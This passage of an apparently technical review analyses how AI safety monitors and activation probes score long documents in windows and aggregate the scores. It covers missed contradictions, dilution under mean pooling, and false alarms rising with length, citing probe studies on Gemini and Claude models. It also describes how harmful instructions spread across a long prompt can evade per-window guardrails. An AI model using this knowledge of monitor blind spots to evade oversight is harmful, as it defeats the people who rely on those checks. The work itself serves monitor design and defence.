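Overlap seems wasteful in tests of document search, where software also splits texts into windows. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, tested a system that searches Wikipedia and gives the most relevant passages to a language model. Overlaps of 10% to 20% changed the share of exactly correct answers by no more than 0.1 percentage points, and at 20% the system stored a quarter more windows. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) reports that overlaps of 32 and 64 tokens lowered the recall of relevant evidence in English articles by 3.0 and 3.9 points, although the confidence interval for the smaller overlap includes zero. In Chinese articles, recall hardly changed. In *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026), an overlap of half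 the window increased the running time from 43 to 80 minutes, and the average retrieval score fell from 81.9 to 80.8.

These results are weak evidence about monitors. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* suggests that recall fell because duplicated text took up some of the limited room a search system has for the text it retrieves. A monitor scores every window and has no such limit. If its operator halves the stride, all the old windows remain and the new ones only add scores, so the highest score cannot fall, and neither can recall under the maximum rule. Halving the stride does require more computation and may cause more false alarms, though neighbouring windows share text and their scores are correlated.

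The search studies also average over many questions, and a boundary splits the answer to only some of them. A small average gain from overlap could therefore hide a large gain for those split passages, which a monitor might miss without overlap.

Windows can also end between sentences. Bennani and Moslonka found that this worked better than cutting at a fixed number of tokens, and it requires no duplicated text. But *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* found nearly the same recall in English for fixed-size windows (96.7%) and a method that looks for natural breaks in the text (96.8%). A monitor would also need a maximum window length for text without punctuation, and it would still separate sentences that belong together.

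### When the evidence is in different windows

Suppose a classifier is meant to flag reports that contradict themselves about the day of a meeting. Each report gives the day twice, thousands of tokens apart, so no window contains both statements. Four reports are identical except for these two statements. A window that mentions Tuesday scores *t*, and one that mentions Wednesday scores *w*.

| Report | First statement | Second statement | Contradiction? | Window scores |
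|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tuesday | Tuesday | No | *t*, *t* |
| B | Wednesday | Wednesday | No | *w*, *w* |
| C | Tuesday | Wednesday | Yes | *t*, *w* |
| D | Wednesday | Tuesday | Yes | *w*, *t* |

Neither day is suspicious on its own, so a good classifier gives both windows the same score. Then *t* = *w*, all four reports have the same list of scores, and any aggregation rule gives all four the same verdict. The scores don't capture the contradiction because it is a relation between the statements.

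Small accidental differences between the scores do not help much. Suppose *w* is slightly higher than *t*. Report B then scores at least as high as report C in both windows. Under the maximum, the mean and the logical OR, raising a window score never lowers the document score, so the operator cannot flag the contradictory report C without also flagging the consistent report B. (If *t* is higher, the same holds for report A.) A rule without this property could tell the four reports apart, but only by using the accidental difference to identify the weekday, which would be useless for other contradictions.

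Harmful text can be split into parts that each look innocent alone. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that guardrails that check one window at a time can miss instructions whose parts are spread across a long prompt. The needle test by Chen and colleagues does not measure this weakness, because each needle is a single passage.

How much of a relation between windows can be recovered depends on what the software keeps from each one. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the second-smallest number in a long list by splitting the list between several language models and having another model combine their answers. If each model returns only the second-smallest number in its part, the right answer may be lost. If each returns its two smallest, the right answer is always among them. A safety score is a single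 number, so it preserves almost nothing of what the window contained.

Xu and colleagues express the quality of such a system, relative to a perfect answer, as a product of three ratios:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

ρ_agg falls when the combining step is imperfect, and ρ_model falls when the models make mistakes on their own windows. ρ_task measures what is lost by splitting the text, even if every window's output is as good as its format allows and an ideal rule combines them. If ρ_task is low, neither a more accurate classifier nor a better aggregation rule can make up for it.

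Their experiments, which used language models from 2024 and inputs of 128,000 tokens, show how much this depends on the task. In one task, the model had to look up the value for a given key, a fact found in a single place. In another, it had to identify a character whose name the researchers had masked throughout a script, which requires clues from many scenes. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

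| How the model read the input | Looking up a value | Identifying the character |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input at once | 15% | 18% |
| Windows of 64,000 tokens | 91% | 17% |
| Windows of 16,000 tokens | 100% | 7% |
| Windows of 1,000 tokens | 99% | 4% |

Splitting the text raised accuracy on the first task but lowered it on the second. Adding a 1,000-token overlap to windows of 4,000 or 16,000 tokens left accuracy on the second task unchanged, at 5% and 7% respectively. The model was bad at identifying the character even with the whole script, so there was little accuracy to lose. However, the models passed along written answers, which can carry far more information than a safety score.

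*eTracer* (2026) describes a system that searches several documents for evidence for and against a claim. When the documents exceeded a limit of 1,024 tokens, the researchers divided them into groups and processed each group separately. They kept each document whole, so any harm from splitting had to come from separating documents. The F1 score for citing the right evidence was 76.3 for these inputs and 85.6 for inputs that fitted within the limit. The loss was larger for supporting than for contradicting evidence. *eTracer* attributes this to claims that need partial evidence from several documents. But the split inputs were also longer and may have been harder anyway.

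### Monitors that carry earlier text forward

The argument about the four reports assumes that a window's score depends only on the text in that window. This is true when a text encoder or guardrail model processes each window separately. It is not true of an activation probe on a causal language model, the usual kind, in which the activations for each token depend on that token and all earlier ones. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the tokens of the document, the two kinds of score are

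separate window starting at token *s*: score = *f*(*x*ₛ, …, *x*ₛ₊*w*₋₁), where *w* is the window length

probe reading at token *t*: score = *g*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

When the model reaches "Wednesday" in report C, it can attend to "Tuesday" thousands of tokens earlier. Its activations can therefore differ from those at the same place in report B, where both statements mention Wednesday. A probe trained to detect contradictions could then score the two reports differently, and an aggregation rule would have that difference to use.

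But the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the first statement cannot reflect the second. A relation between two parts can affect the activations only from the later part onwards, and earlier readings add only noise.

Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard tests this on harmless text. Each example in the HaluBench dataset has a passage, a question and an answer, and the monitor has to judge whether the passage supports the answer. It must therefore relate the answer, at the end of the input, to some part of the passage before it. For inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, with long stored examples, reading the hidden state only at the last token gave an AUROC of 0.607. Reading it at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores lowered the AUROC to 0.562, although the same pooling had raised it on harmful content.

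Ronchetti attributes the fall to the earlier readings, which come before the answer and so cannot be used to judge it. At most one of the two highest scores can come from the last token, so at least half of the pooled score always comes from an earlier position. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.563 to 0.653 without pooling and 0.516 to 0.607 with it), so the size of the fall is uncertain. But pooling clearly did not bring the large gain it brought on harmful content, where the harm was spread through the prompt and many positions could reveal it.

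A monitor may also fail to use earlier text that it can access. At the last token, the model can attend to the whole passage and the whole answer, yet the score from that token on long inputs was 0.607, not far above chance. On inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, the last token alone reached 0.853 with stored examples of mixed lengths. Ronchetti again attributes the weak result on long inputs to compression.

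For kNNGuard's separate text encoder, Ronchetti instead split the passage into windows of about 256 tokens, with an overlap of 64, and attached the question and answer to each one. This gave the encoder both sides of the relation, but AUROC was still only 0.467. The result is weak evidence about the effect of splitting, because kNNGuard's standard encoder was also close to chance on short inputs that needed no splitting. The encoder compares texts by general similarity, which is too coarse to show whether an answer follows from a passage.

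An operator can attach the answer to every window because they know which text needs checking, but an operator monitoring for harmful text does not know in advance which parts of a document belong together. The monitor could score every pair of windows, but that means 231 pairs for the 22 windows SusFactor needs to cover a 10,000-token report, and about two million for the 2,005 windows it needs to cover GPT-6 Astra's longest prompt. Scoring pairs would still miss a meaning that depends on three windows.

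A text encoder can carry context between windows if it processes the document before the software divides it. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) illustrates the problem with the sentence "He became emperor in 1804." If the encoder processes this sentence separately, the result contains no sign that "he" is Napoleon, whom an earlier paragraph names. In a method called late chunking, the encoder processes all the text together, and the software then averages the token vectors within each window. For window *i*, covering the set of tokens *c*ᵢ, the result is

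vector for window *i* = (1/|*c*ᵢ|) Σₜ *h*ₜ, summed over the tokens *t* in *c*ᵢ

where *h*ₜ is the vector that the encoder computed for token *t* with the whole text in view. Unlike a causal model, such an encoder can attend in both directions, so the vector for an early window can also reflect later text. To test the benefit, the researchers rewrote paragraphs about football so that they no longer named their subject. Ordinary search, with a separate vector for each paragraph, became much worse at finding them, while methods that used the surrounding document did not show the same sharp decline.

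*Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a system that uses a BERT encoder to turn each window into a vector, then processes all the vectors together in another attention layer before making a single decision. A vector can hold far more information than a score, and could in principle record which weekday a window mentions. Whether it does depends on training, since the encoder has to preserve that detail before there is any sign that it matters.

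Late chunking avoids that difficulty only for text that fits in the encoder. The encoders in *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* accept up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as BERT but less than a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's limit. Other systems add a view of the whole text, such as a summary or a second reader. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) keeps the undivided document alongside progressively smaller pieces.

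## Should the scores be combined by maximum, mean or something between?

A monitor can give every window a reasonable score and still misjudge the document if it combines the scores badly. If it takes the mean, hundreds of benign windows can outweigh a harmful one, and if it takes the maximum, a single benign window with an unusually high score will flag the document. Developers have tried many rules between these two, and the best one depends on how much of the document is harmful and how erratic the benign scores are.

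### Seven rules applied to three documents

Suppose a document has *N* windows with scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, in order. The rules for combining these scores work the same way for an activation probe's token scores.

| Rule | Document score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ |
| Maximum | maxᵢ *s*ᵢ |
| Top-*k* mean | (1/*k*) (*s*₍₁₎ + … + *s*₍ₖ₎), where *s*₍₁₎ is the highest score, *s*₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on |
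| Softmax weighting | Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ) |
| Noisy-or | 1 − Πᵢ (1 − *s*ᵢ) |
| Exponential moving average | maxᵢ *e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ = α*s*ᵢ + (1 − α)*e*ᵢ₋₁ and *e*₀ = 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | maxᵢ (1/*r*) (*s*ᵢ₋ᵣ₊₁ + … + *s*ᵢ) |

The top-*k* mean is the maximum when *k* is 1 and the mean when *k* is *N*. Softmax weighting covers the same range through its temperature τ. When τ is near zero, almost all the weight goes to the highest score, and when τ is large, every score counts almost equally. Attention probes use a variant in which the weights come from a separate learned score, so a token can get a large weight without looking harmful itself.

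Noisy-or treats each score as the probability that its window is harmful, assumes that the windows are independent, and computes the probability that at least one is harmful. The last two rules depend on the order of the windows. An exponential moving average carries a running score forward, and α sets how quickly older scores fade. A rolling mean averages each run of *r* neighbouring scores. Both rules then take the highest of these running scores or averages.

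We can compare the rules on three hypothetical documents of 200 windows each. In the first, which is benign, every window scores 0.02. In the second, one window scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.02, as might happen with one harmful paragraph in a long manual. In the third, 20 windows score 0.4 and the rest score 0.02, as might happen when a harmful theme runs through a conversation but no single window is clearly harmful.

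| Rule | Benign document | One window at 0.95 | 20 windows at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.058 |
| Maximum | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Top-2 mean | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Top-8 mean | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Softmax weighting, τ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Noisy-or | 0.98 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.40 if adjacent, 0.21 if evenly spaced |
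| Maximum of rolling means, *r* = 10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.40 if adjacent, 0.06 if evenly spaced |

With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum catches the document with one high window and misses the one with 20 moderate windows. The mean misses both. Noisy-or flags all three documents, including the benign one, because 200 small probabilities combine to nearly 1.

Each rule therefore needs its own threshold. Noisy-or ranks the three documents correctly, so a threshold of 0.99 would separate them. The mean would also work with a threshold of 0.022 if benign documents always scored exactly 0.02. In practice benign scores vary, and a rule is useful only if harmful documents stand out from that variation.

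### Concentrated and scattered harm

Suppose the scores of benign windows are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ. In a harmful document, *k* of the *N* scores are higher by δ.

Averaging cancels much of the noise, so the mean of *N* benign scores has a standard deviation of only σ/√*N*. The *k* raised windows lift the mean by *k*δ/*N*. Dividing the lift by the noise gives the mean's signal-to-noise ratio:

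(*k*δ/*N*) / (σ/√*N*) = *k*δ / (σ√*N*)

The maximum has to contend with the highest benign score. Among *N* independent normal scores, the highest typically lies about σ√(2 ln *N*) above the average (slightly less when *N* is small). A single raised window stands out only if

δ > about σ√(2 ln *N*)

This is 3.3σ for 200 windows and 3.9σ for the 2,005 windows that SusFactor needs for GPT-6 Astra's longest prompt. With the mean, a single window's score would have to rise by 42σ in the shorter document and 134σ in the longer one to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. The maximum is therefore far better at finding a short passage in a long document.

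The mean works better when harm is spread out. If a fixed fraction *f* of the windows is harmful, *k* equals *fN* and the signal-to-noise ratio becomes *f*δ√*N*/σ, which grows with the length of the document. A rise in score that is too small to notice in one window becomes detectable when enough windows share it.

The next table gives the recall these assumptions imply for documents of 200 windows. Each rule's threshold is set so that 1% of benign documents exceed it.

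| Raised windows | Rise in each | Recall with the mean | Recall with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5σ | 2% | 87% |
| 5 | 3σ | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 2σ | 69% | 45% |
| 40 | 1σ | 69% | 8% |

Rolling means are useful because harmful text is often continuous. Averaging *r* neighbouring scores reduces the noise from σ to σ/√*r*, and if all *r* windows are harmful, the average still rises by the full δ. The rise needed then falls from about σ√(2 ln *N*) to about σ√(2 ln *N*)/√*r*. For *N* = 200 windows and *r* = 10, that is a drop from 3.3σ to 1σ. If only one of the ten windows is harmful, however, the average rises by only a tenth as much, so that window's score has to rise by about 10σ. Rolling means work best when *r* is close to the number of windows the harmful passage spans.

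In *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2004), David Donoho and Jiashun Jin worked out how much some of *N* values must be raised for any method to detect the rise as *N* grows. When the number of raised values is well above √*N*, the mean can detect them even if each rise is tiny. When it is below about the fourth root of *N*, the maximum does as well as any other method. In between, the maximum misses some signals that a better method can detect. For 200 windows, the boundaries are about 14 and 4 raised windows, but these are only a rough guide because the theory describes very large *N*.

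Donoho and Jin's method, higher criticism, works across the whole range without knowing *k* in advance. It first turns each window score into a p-value, the share of benign windows that score at least as high. It then sorts these from smallest to largest, *p*₍₁₎ to *p*₍*N*₎, and computes

HC = maxᵢ √*N* (*i*/*N* − *p*₍*i*₎) / √(*p*₍*i*₎(1 − *p*₍*i*₎))

Higher criticism counts the windows with p-values below each threshold, compares that count to the number expected in a benign document, and keeps the largest excess, measured in standard deviations. If 20 of 200 windows have p-values of 0.02 or less, when only 4 are expected, the excess is about 8 standard deviations. The maximum uses only the highest score.

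Real scores violate both assumptions. Neighbouring windows often share a topic, so their errors are correlated and averaging removes less noise than the formulas predict. Benign scores also include more extreme values than a normal distribution, for instance when a harmless text is full of attack vocabulary. These outliers affect the maximum most, because a single high score can get a harmless text flagged.

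### Probes on prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues (January 2026) tested aggregation rules on very sparse harm. Their probes screened prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on only 3,175 prompts, nearly all short. To make long benign prompts, the researchers took coding requests from user traffic and added code repositories until the prompt was close to the model's context limit. They made long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

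In the simplest probe, the document score is the mean of linear token scores. The others first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives a vector *y*ⱼ for token *j*. They then use several heads, each with its own learned vectors. An attention probe has a vector *q*ₕ that sets the weights for head *h* and a vector *v*ₕ that sets the scores:

score = Σₕ Σⱼ *a*ₕⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ), where *a*ₕⱼ = exp(*q*ₕ · *y*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*q*ₕ · *y*ᵢ)

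The hard-maximum probe, which the researchers call MultiMax, drops the weights and keeps each head's highest token score:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)

The rolling-mean attention probe combines the mean and the maximum by computing an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeping the highest. The table gives the error rates on long prompts.

| Probe | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged |
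|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Hard maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Trained with attention, used with hard maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling-mean attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Trained with rolling-mean attention, used with hard maximum | 1.73% | 1.85% |

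The formula predicts the mean's failure. If a harmful request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, each of its tokens would have to score about 28σ higher to raise the mean by three of its own standard deviations. An increase of about 5σ would be enough for the maximum. Averaging over ten tokens would lower this to about 1.7σ if token scores were independent, which helps explain how the rolling-mean probe could miss few attacks while flagging little benign code.

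According to the paper's text, the attention probe's softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that it flags too many benign prompts, but this looks like a mistake. In the results table, the probe misses 87.88% of long attacks and flags no benign prompts. In a second table, for which the researchers chose thresholds with different weights, it misses 92.21% and again flags no benign prompts. These figures fit the dilution of attention in long texts, and the paper's own explanation that a hard maximum helps by preventing dilution.

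An attention probe's weights can still work on long prompts if the probe learns them from long prompts. One that the team trained this way missed only 1.34% of attacks.

The hard-maximum probes' false positives are partly due to their thresholds, which the researchers chose on short prompts, where the highest benign token score is lower because there are fewer tokens. A separate threshold for long prompts might have reduced the 82.14%, but we can't tell by how much from error rates at a single threshold. The rule also adds up the highest score from each head, so a benign prompt can collect high values from 20 unrelated places. The hard-maximum probes varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting values. For each design, the researchers trained 100 versions and reported the one that did best on the validation data.

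Differences between the best probes are small. The miss rates in the table all match whole numbers out of 231 attacks, so 3.03% is seven misses and 1.73% is four. The researchers estimated how often the selected probe would win if they repeated the training and selection. It beat the mean linear probe every time, the attention probe more than 99% of the time, and the version used with a hard maximum only 48% of the time. They still preferred the selected probe because its results were more stable.

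An automated search reached similar designs. The researchers gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. They picked two of the roughly 2,500 resulting designs to study, and both take a maximum over tokens. The later one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long benign prompts. This support for maximum-like rules is not entirely independent, because AlphaEvolve's scoring included some long prompts, while the researchers designed and tuned the other probes on short ones.

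The selected probe's balance of errors also depends on how heavily its operator weighs missed attacks. In the second table, where a missed attack counted a fifth as much, the rolling-mean attention probe flagged only 0.37% of long benign prompts but missed 9.96% of long attacks.

### Why the mean does well on short texts

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports nearly the reverse ranking. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a poor answer could do serious harm. These include requests for medical advice as well as dangerous requests. The researchers wrote the training examples with GPT-4o and tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and red-teaming prompts.

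In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best, with small differences between them. Using only the last token's score consistently did poorly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means over 40 tokens came close to the best three only on a medical dataset. The paper's explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its context, and only the best three rules use every token. The maximum depends only on the highest-scoring token, which may be enough when a few specific words determine whether the conversation is high-stakes.

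Length is probably another reason. These texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 900,000 for the long Gemini prompts. If 100 tokens are relevant, the mean's signal-to-noise ratio is 5.8δ/σ at the shorter length and 0.1δ/σ at the longer one. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention probes did slightly better than maximum-based ones on public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source.

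Even on short texts, no single rule works best for every concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared ways of pooling activations to detect whether sentences concern environmental, social or governance matters. The last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for the other two. The study pooled each component of the activations before classifying them, whereas a monitor combines scores after classification.

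Rules that weigh every token can also give the wrong result because of a single word. The attention probe in the high-stakes study flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency". In another case, the probe gave a suspicious word a high score but put most of the attention weight on innocuous words, so it did not flag the text. Learned weighting adds a second source of error, because the probe has to estimate both how harmful a token looks and how much it matters.

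At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model found 55%. The researchers conclude that probes like these should not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

### Training when only the document has a label

A label usually applies to a whole document or conversation, and nobody has marked which tokens made the text harmful. Machine-learning researchers call this multiple-instance learning. Each document is a "bag" of instances, which here are windows or tokens, and only the bag has a label. The classic version assumes that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. The maximum and noisy-or express that assumption directly, but it doesn't fit the high-stakes label well because that label depends on context.

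In this setting, the aggregation rule also determines what a classifier learns. If training uses the maximum, only the highest-scoring token in each document affects the update, so the classifier can learn to rely on a few words that happen to be common in harmful examples. If training uses the mean, the classifier learns to give every token in a harmful document a higher score, including those in an opening greeting.

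*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise developed at Anthropic. The probe reads a Claude model's activations while the model writes an answer, and it can stop the answer at any point. It therefore has to score unfinished exchanges, although each training label applies to a finished one.

The researchers illustrate the difficulty with two exchanges that share a harmless opening, only one of which later becomes harmful. Ordinary training at every token labels the opening "harmless" in one exchange and "harmful" in the other, which pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 for plainly harmless text. Two changes to the training address this.

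1. The probe averages its raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single token with a freak activation cannot flag the whole exchange. If *z*ₜ is the raw score at token *t*, the average is *z̄*ₜ = (1/16)(*z*ₜ₋₁₅ + … + *z*ₜ).
2. The training penalty at each position, written ℓₜ here, gets a softmax weight based on that average:

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜℓₜ, where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(*z̄*ᵤ/τ)

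With τ = 1, the setting used, a position with an average of 3 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an average of −5. In a harmful exchange, the probe receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, as long as it scores the harmful part highly. In a harmless exchange, any confident false alarm gets a large weight and so a large penalty. This rule weights the training penalties, whereas the softmax rule in the table of rules weights the scores themselves.

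In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. One flag at any point blocks the rest of the answer, so the final step still takes the maximum of the smoothed scores.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set thresholds so that 0.1% of ordinary conversations would be refused. Attacks succeeded most often when the probe had neither change. Either change alone lowered the success rate, and both together lowered it furthest, to about 1.4%. They cut these exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result does not cover prompts as long as the longest in the Gemini study.

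An exponential moving average smooths less as α increases. If token scores vary independently, it reduces noise as much as a plain average over (2 − α)/α tokens. That is 19 tokens at α = 0.1 but only three at α = 0.5, the value used in the Gemini study. So little smoothing may be one reason the study's moving-average probe flagged 13.55% of long benign prompts.

A probe can also do badly because it aggregates token scores differently in use than in training. The Gemini probe trained with attention flagged 43.97% of long benign prompts when the researchers switched it to a hard maximum. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar problem with classifiers fitted only to the last token. Scoring every token and keeping the maximum lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10, while taking the mean made no significant difference. The study notes that this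 does not show that a classifier trained on every token would do worse.

### False alarms from technical terms

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to the aggregation rule. A biologist's harmless question and a request for help with a weapon can contain the same technical terms, and rules that emphasise the highest scores let a few such terms decide the verdict. The researchers argue that adding benign scientific examples to the training data has not solved this.

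Their probe keeps the 16-token averages but trains on the mean of the eight highest. Training also includes a penalty when the averages vary a lot within a benign exchange, to discourage isolated spikes. The penalty excludes harmful exchanges because a harmful request and the later elaboration may be far apart. Applying it to all exchanges gave worse results.

According to the paper, this raised the share of harmful exchanges detected at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% compared with strong earlier probes. The figure is probably in percentage points, because the paper's reported 16.80% gain on another measure matches the difference between two scores, 65.35% and 82.15%.

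That other measure is log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the lowest rates more weight than ordinary AUROC does. The table shows it for probes on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training rule | Biological tests | Chemical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling-mean attention, from the Gemini study | 56.50% | 70.11% |
| Softmax-weighted loss, from *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 65.35% | 78.93% |
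| Mean of the top eight averages | 78.83% | 80.96% |
| Mean of the top eight, with the penalty | 82.15% | 81.68% |

The gain is large on the biological tests and small on the chemical ones. Much of the biological gain comes from one private set of conversations, on which the new probe scored 68.29% and the rolling-mean attention probe scored 19.58%. On the general high-stakes datasets, the new probe was slightly behind the best alternative. He and colleagues suggest that the texts in those datasets are too short for sustained evidence to build up, at about 300 tokens compared with an average of about 3,000 in their weapons-related exchanges.

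The method requires less separate evidence than its description suggests. A new 16-token average begins at every token, so a single high-scoring term is part of 16 consecutive averages, and all eight of the highest can contain it. The probe also uses the top-eight rule only in training. After training, it uses an exponential moving average, as the Anthropic probe does. The improvement therefore comes from what the probe learned to score highly, and it does not show that applying a top-eight mean to an existing classifier would give the same benefit.

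To test the explanation directly, the researchers put 64 alarming biological terms into innocent contexts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, to make 448 harmless prompts. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these than on the main tests. The new probe's AUROC was 1.53 percentage points higher than the softmax-weighted probe's with Llama and 2.66 points higher with Qwen3, but it came second overall with both models. It still flagged questions about a video game in which players spread a disease. Aggregation seems to account for some of these false alarms, but a classifier that gives harmless uses of a term high scores throughout a passage will flag them under almost any aggregation rule.

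### How many windows should count?

In tests by He and colleagues, the best *k* was 8, and both 4 and 16 did worse. Those tests used averages that start one token apart. Eight would be a poor choice for a monitor that scores long windows, because a 120-token passage contains 120 token scores but may touch only one or two windows. On average, a passage of *m* tokens touches (*m* + *W* − 1)/*S* windows of length *W* and stride *S*. For 120 tokens, this is 1.4 windows with SusFactor's settings, 2.2 with HaloGuard's example setting and 3.9 with F5's default.

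Averaging more windows than the harmful passage touches brings back dilution. With SusFactor's settings, a harmful passage often lies in a single window. If that window scores 0.95 and the next highest scores 0.02, the top-two mean is 0.485, just below the default threshold of 0.5, so the monitor misses a passage that the maximum would have caught. Half-overlapping windows make a top-two mean safer because the passage usually appears in at least two of them, although the second may contain only part of it.

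On kNNGuard's long harmful-content prompts, averaging the two highest scores gave an AUROC of 0.828 (95% confidence interval 0.790 to 0.861), only slightly better than the 0.815 from taking the maximum. Ronchetti chose the average because it is less sensitive to a single outlier. The harm in these prompts is spread out, so the second-highest score usually comes from harmful text too, which favours averaging.

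## Why do false alarms rise with document length?

If one flagged window is enough to flag the whole document, each added window is another chance for a false alarm. A classifier with a low, constant error rate per window can therefore flag most long, harmless documents.

### From windows to documents

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of benign windows, and its errors on different windows are independent. A benign document passes only if all *N* of its windows pass. Each one passes with probability 1 − *p*, so they all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which gives

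per-document false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

A document of one million tokens fills 1,954 separate windows of 512 tokens. If the classifier wrongly flags one benign window in 1,000, the chance that all 1,954 windows of a benign document pass is 0.999¹⁹⁵⁴, or about 14%. The classifier therefore flags about 86% of benign documents of this length. The table shows other cases.

| Per-window rate | 10,000 tokens (20 windows) | 100,000 tokens (196 windows) | 1,000,000 tokens (1,954 windows) |
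|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.2% | 86.1% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 85.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

When *Np* is small, the false-alarm rate per document is close to *Np*, so a document twice as long is about twice as likely to cause a false alarm. The growth slows only when most documents already cause one.

Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. Anyone who runs enough tests will probably get a false positive from at least one of them, even if each test is reliable. The usual answer is to make each test stricter. If the operator will accept a per-document rate of α, solving the formula for *p* gives the Šidák correction, named after the Czech statistician Zbyněk Šidák:

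*p* = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*)

To flag only 1% of benign million-token documents, the classifier can wrongly flag at most about 0.0005% of windows, or one in 194,000. The simpler Bonferroni correction, α/*N*, gives almost the same limit.

Showing that a classifier is this accurate takes a lot of data. If a tester runs *n* independent benign windows and sees no false alarms, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.0005% with that confidence takes about 580,000 benign windows without a false alarm. Testing about 300 full-length benign documents uses the same amount of text and measures the per-document rate directly, without assuming that windows within a document are independent.

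Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured how false alarms rise with length for DeFuse, their small detector of injected instructions. DeFuse scores 15-word windows that start every five words and keeps the highest score. The researchers ran it on 500 benign stretches of email text at each of seven lengths, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The last column applies the formula with a per-window rate of 2%, chosen to fit the measurements.

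| Length (words) | Windows | Benign documents flagged | Formula with *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100.0% | 99.97% |

DeFuse remained good at telling harmful documents from benign ones of the same length, with an AUROC of 1.0000 at 20 words and 0.9978 at 2,000. But at 2,000 words, every benign document had at least one window scoring above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 could no longer distinguish the two.

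A threshold that works on one collection of documents can therefore fail on another. Szczepaniak and colleagues chose a threshold that about 5% of benign emails from the Enron archive would exceed, then applied it unchanged to other documents. It flagged 5.8% of other Enron emails (median length 200 words), 46.0% of Wikipedia articles (979 words) and 83.9% of government reports (6,690 words). They attribute the differences to the number of windows. When they cut every document to 100 words and reset the threshold to match, the rates stayed between 3.6% and 8.5%, which supports this explanation. Length may not explain everything, though. Web pages had a rate of 17.7%, even though their median length of 212 words was close to that of the emails. Either their content caused more alarms or a few very long pages raised the rate.

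### Why the independent formula can mislead

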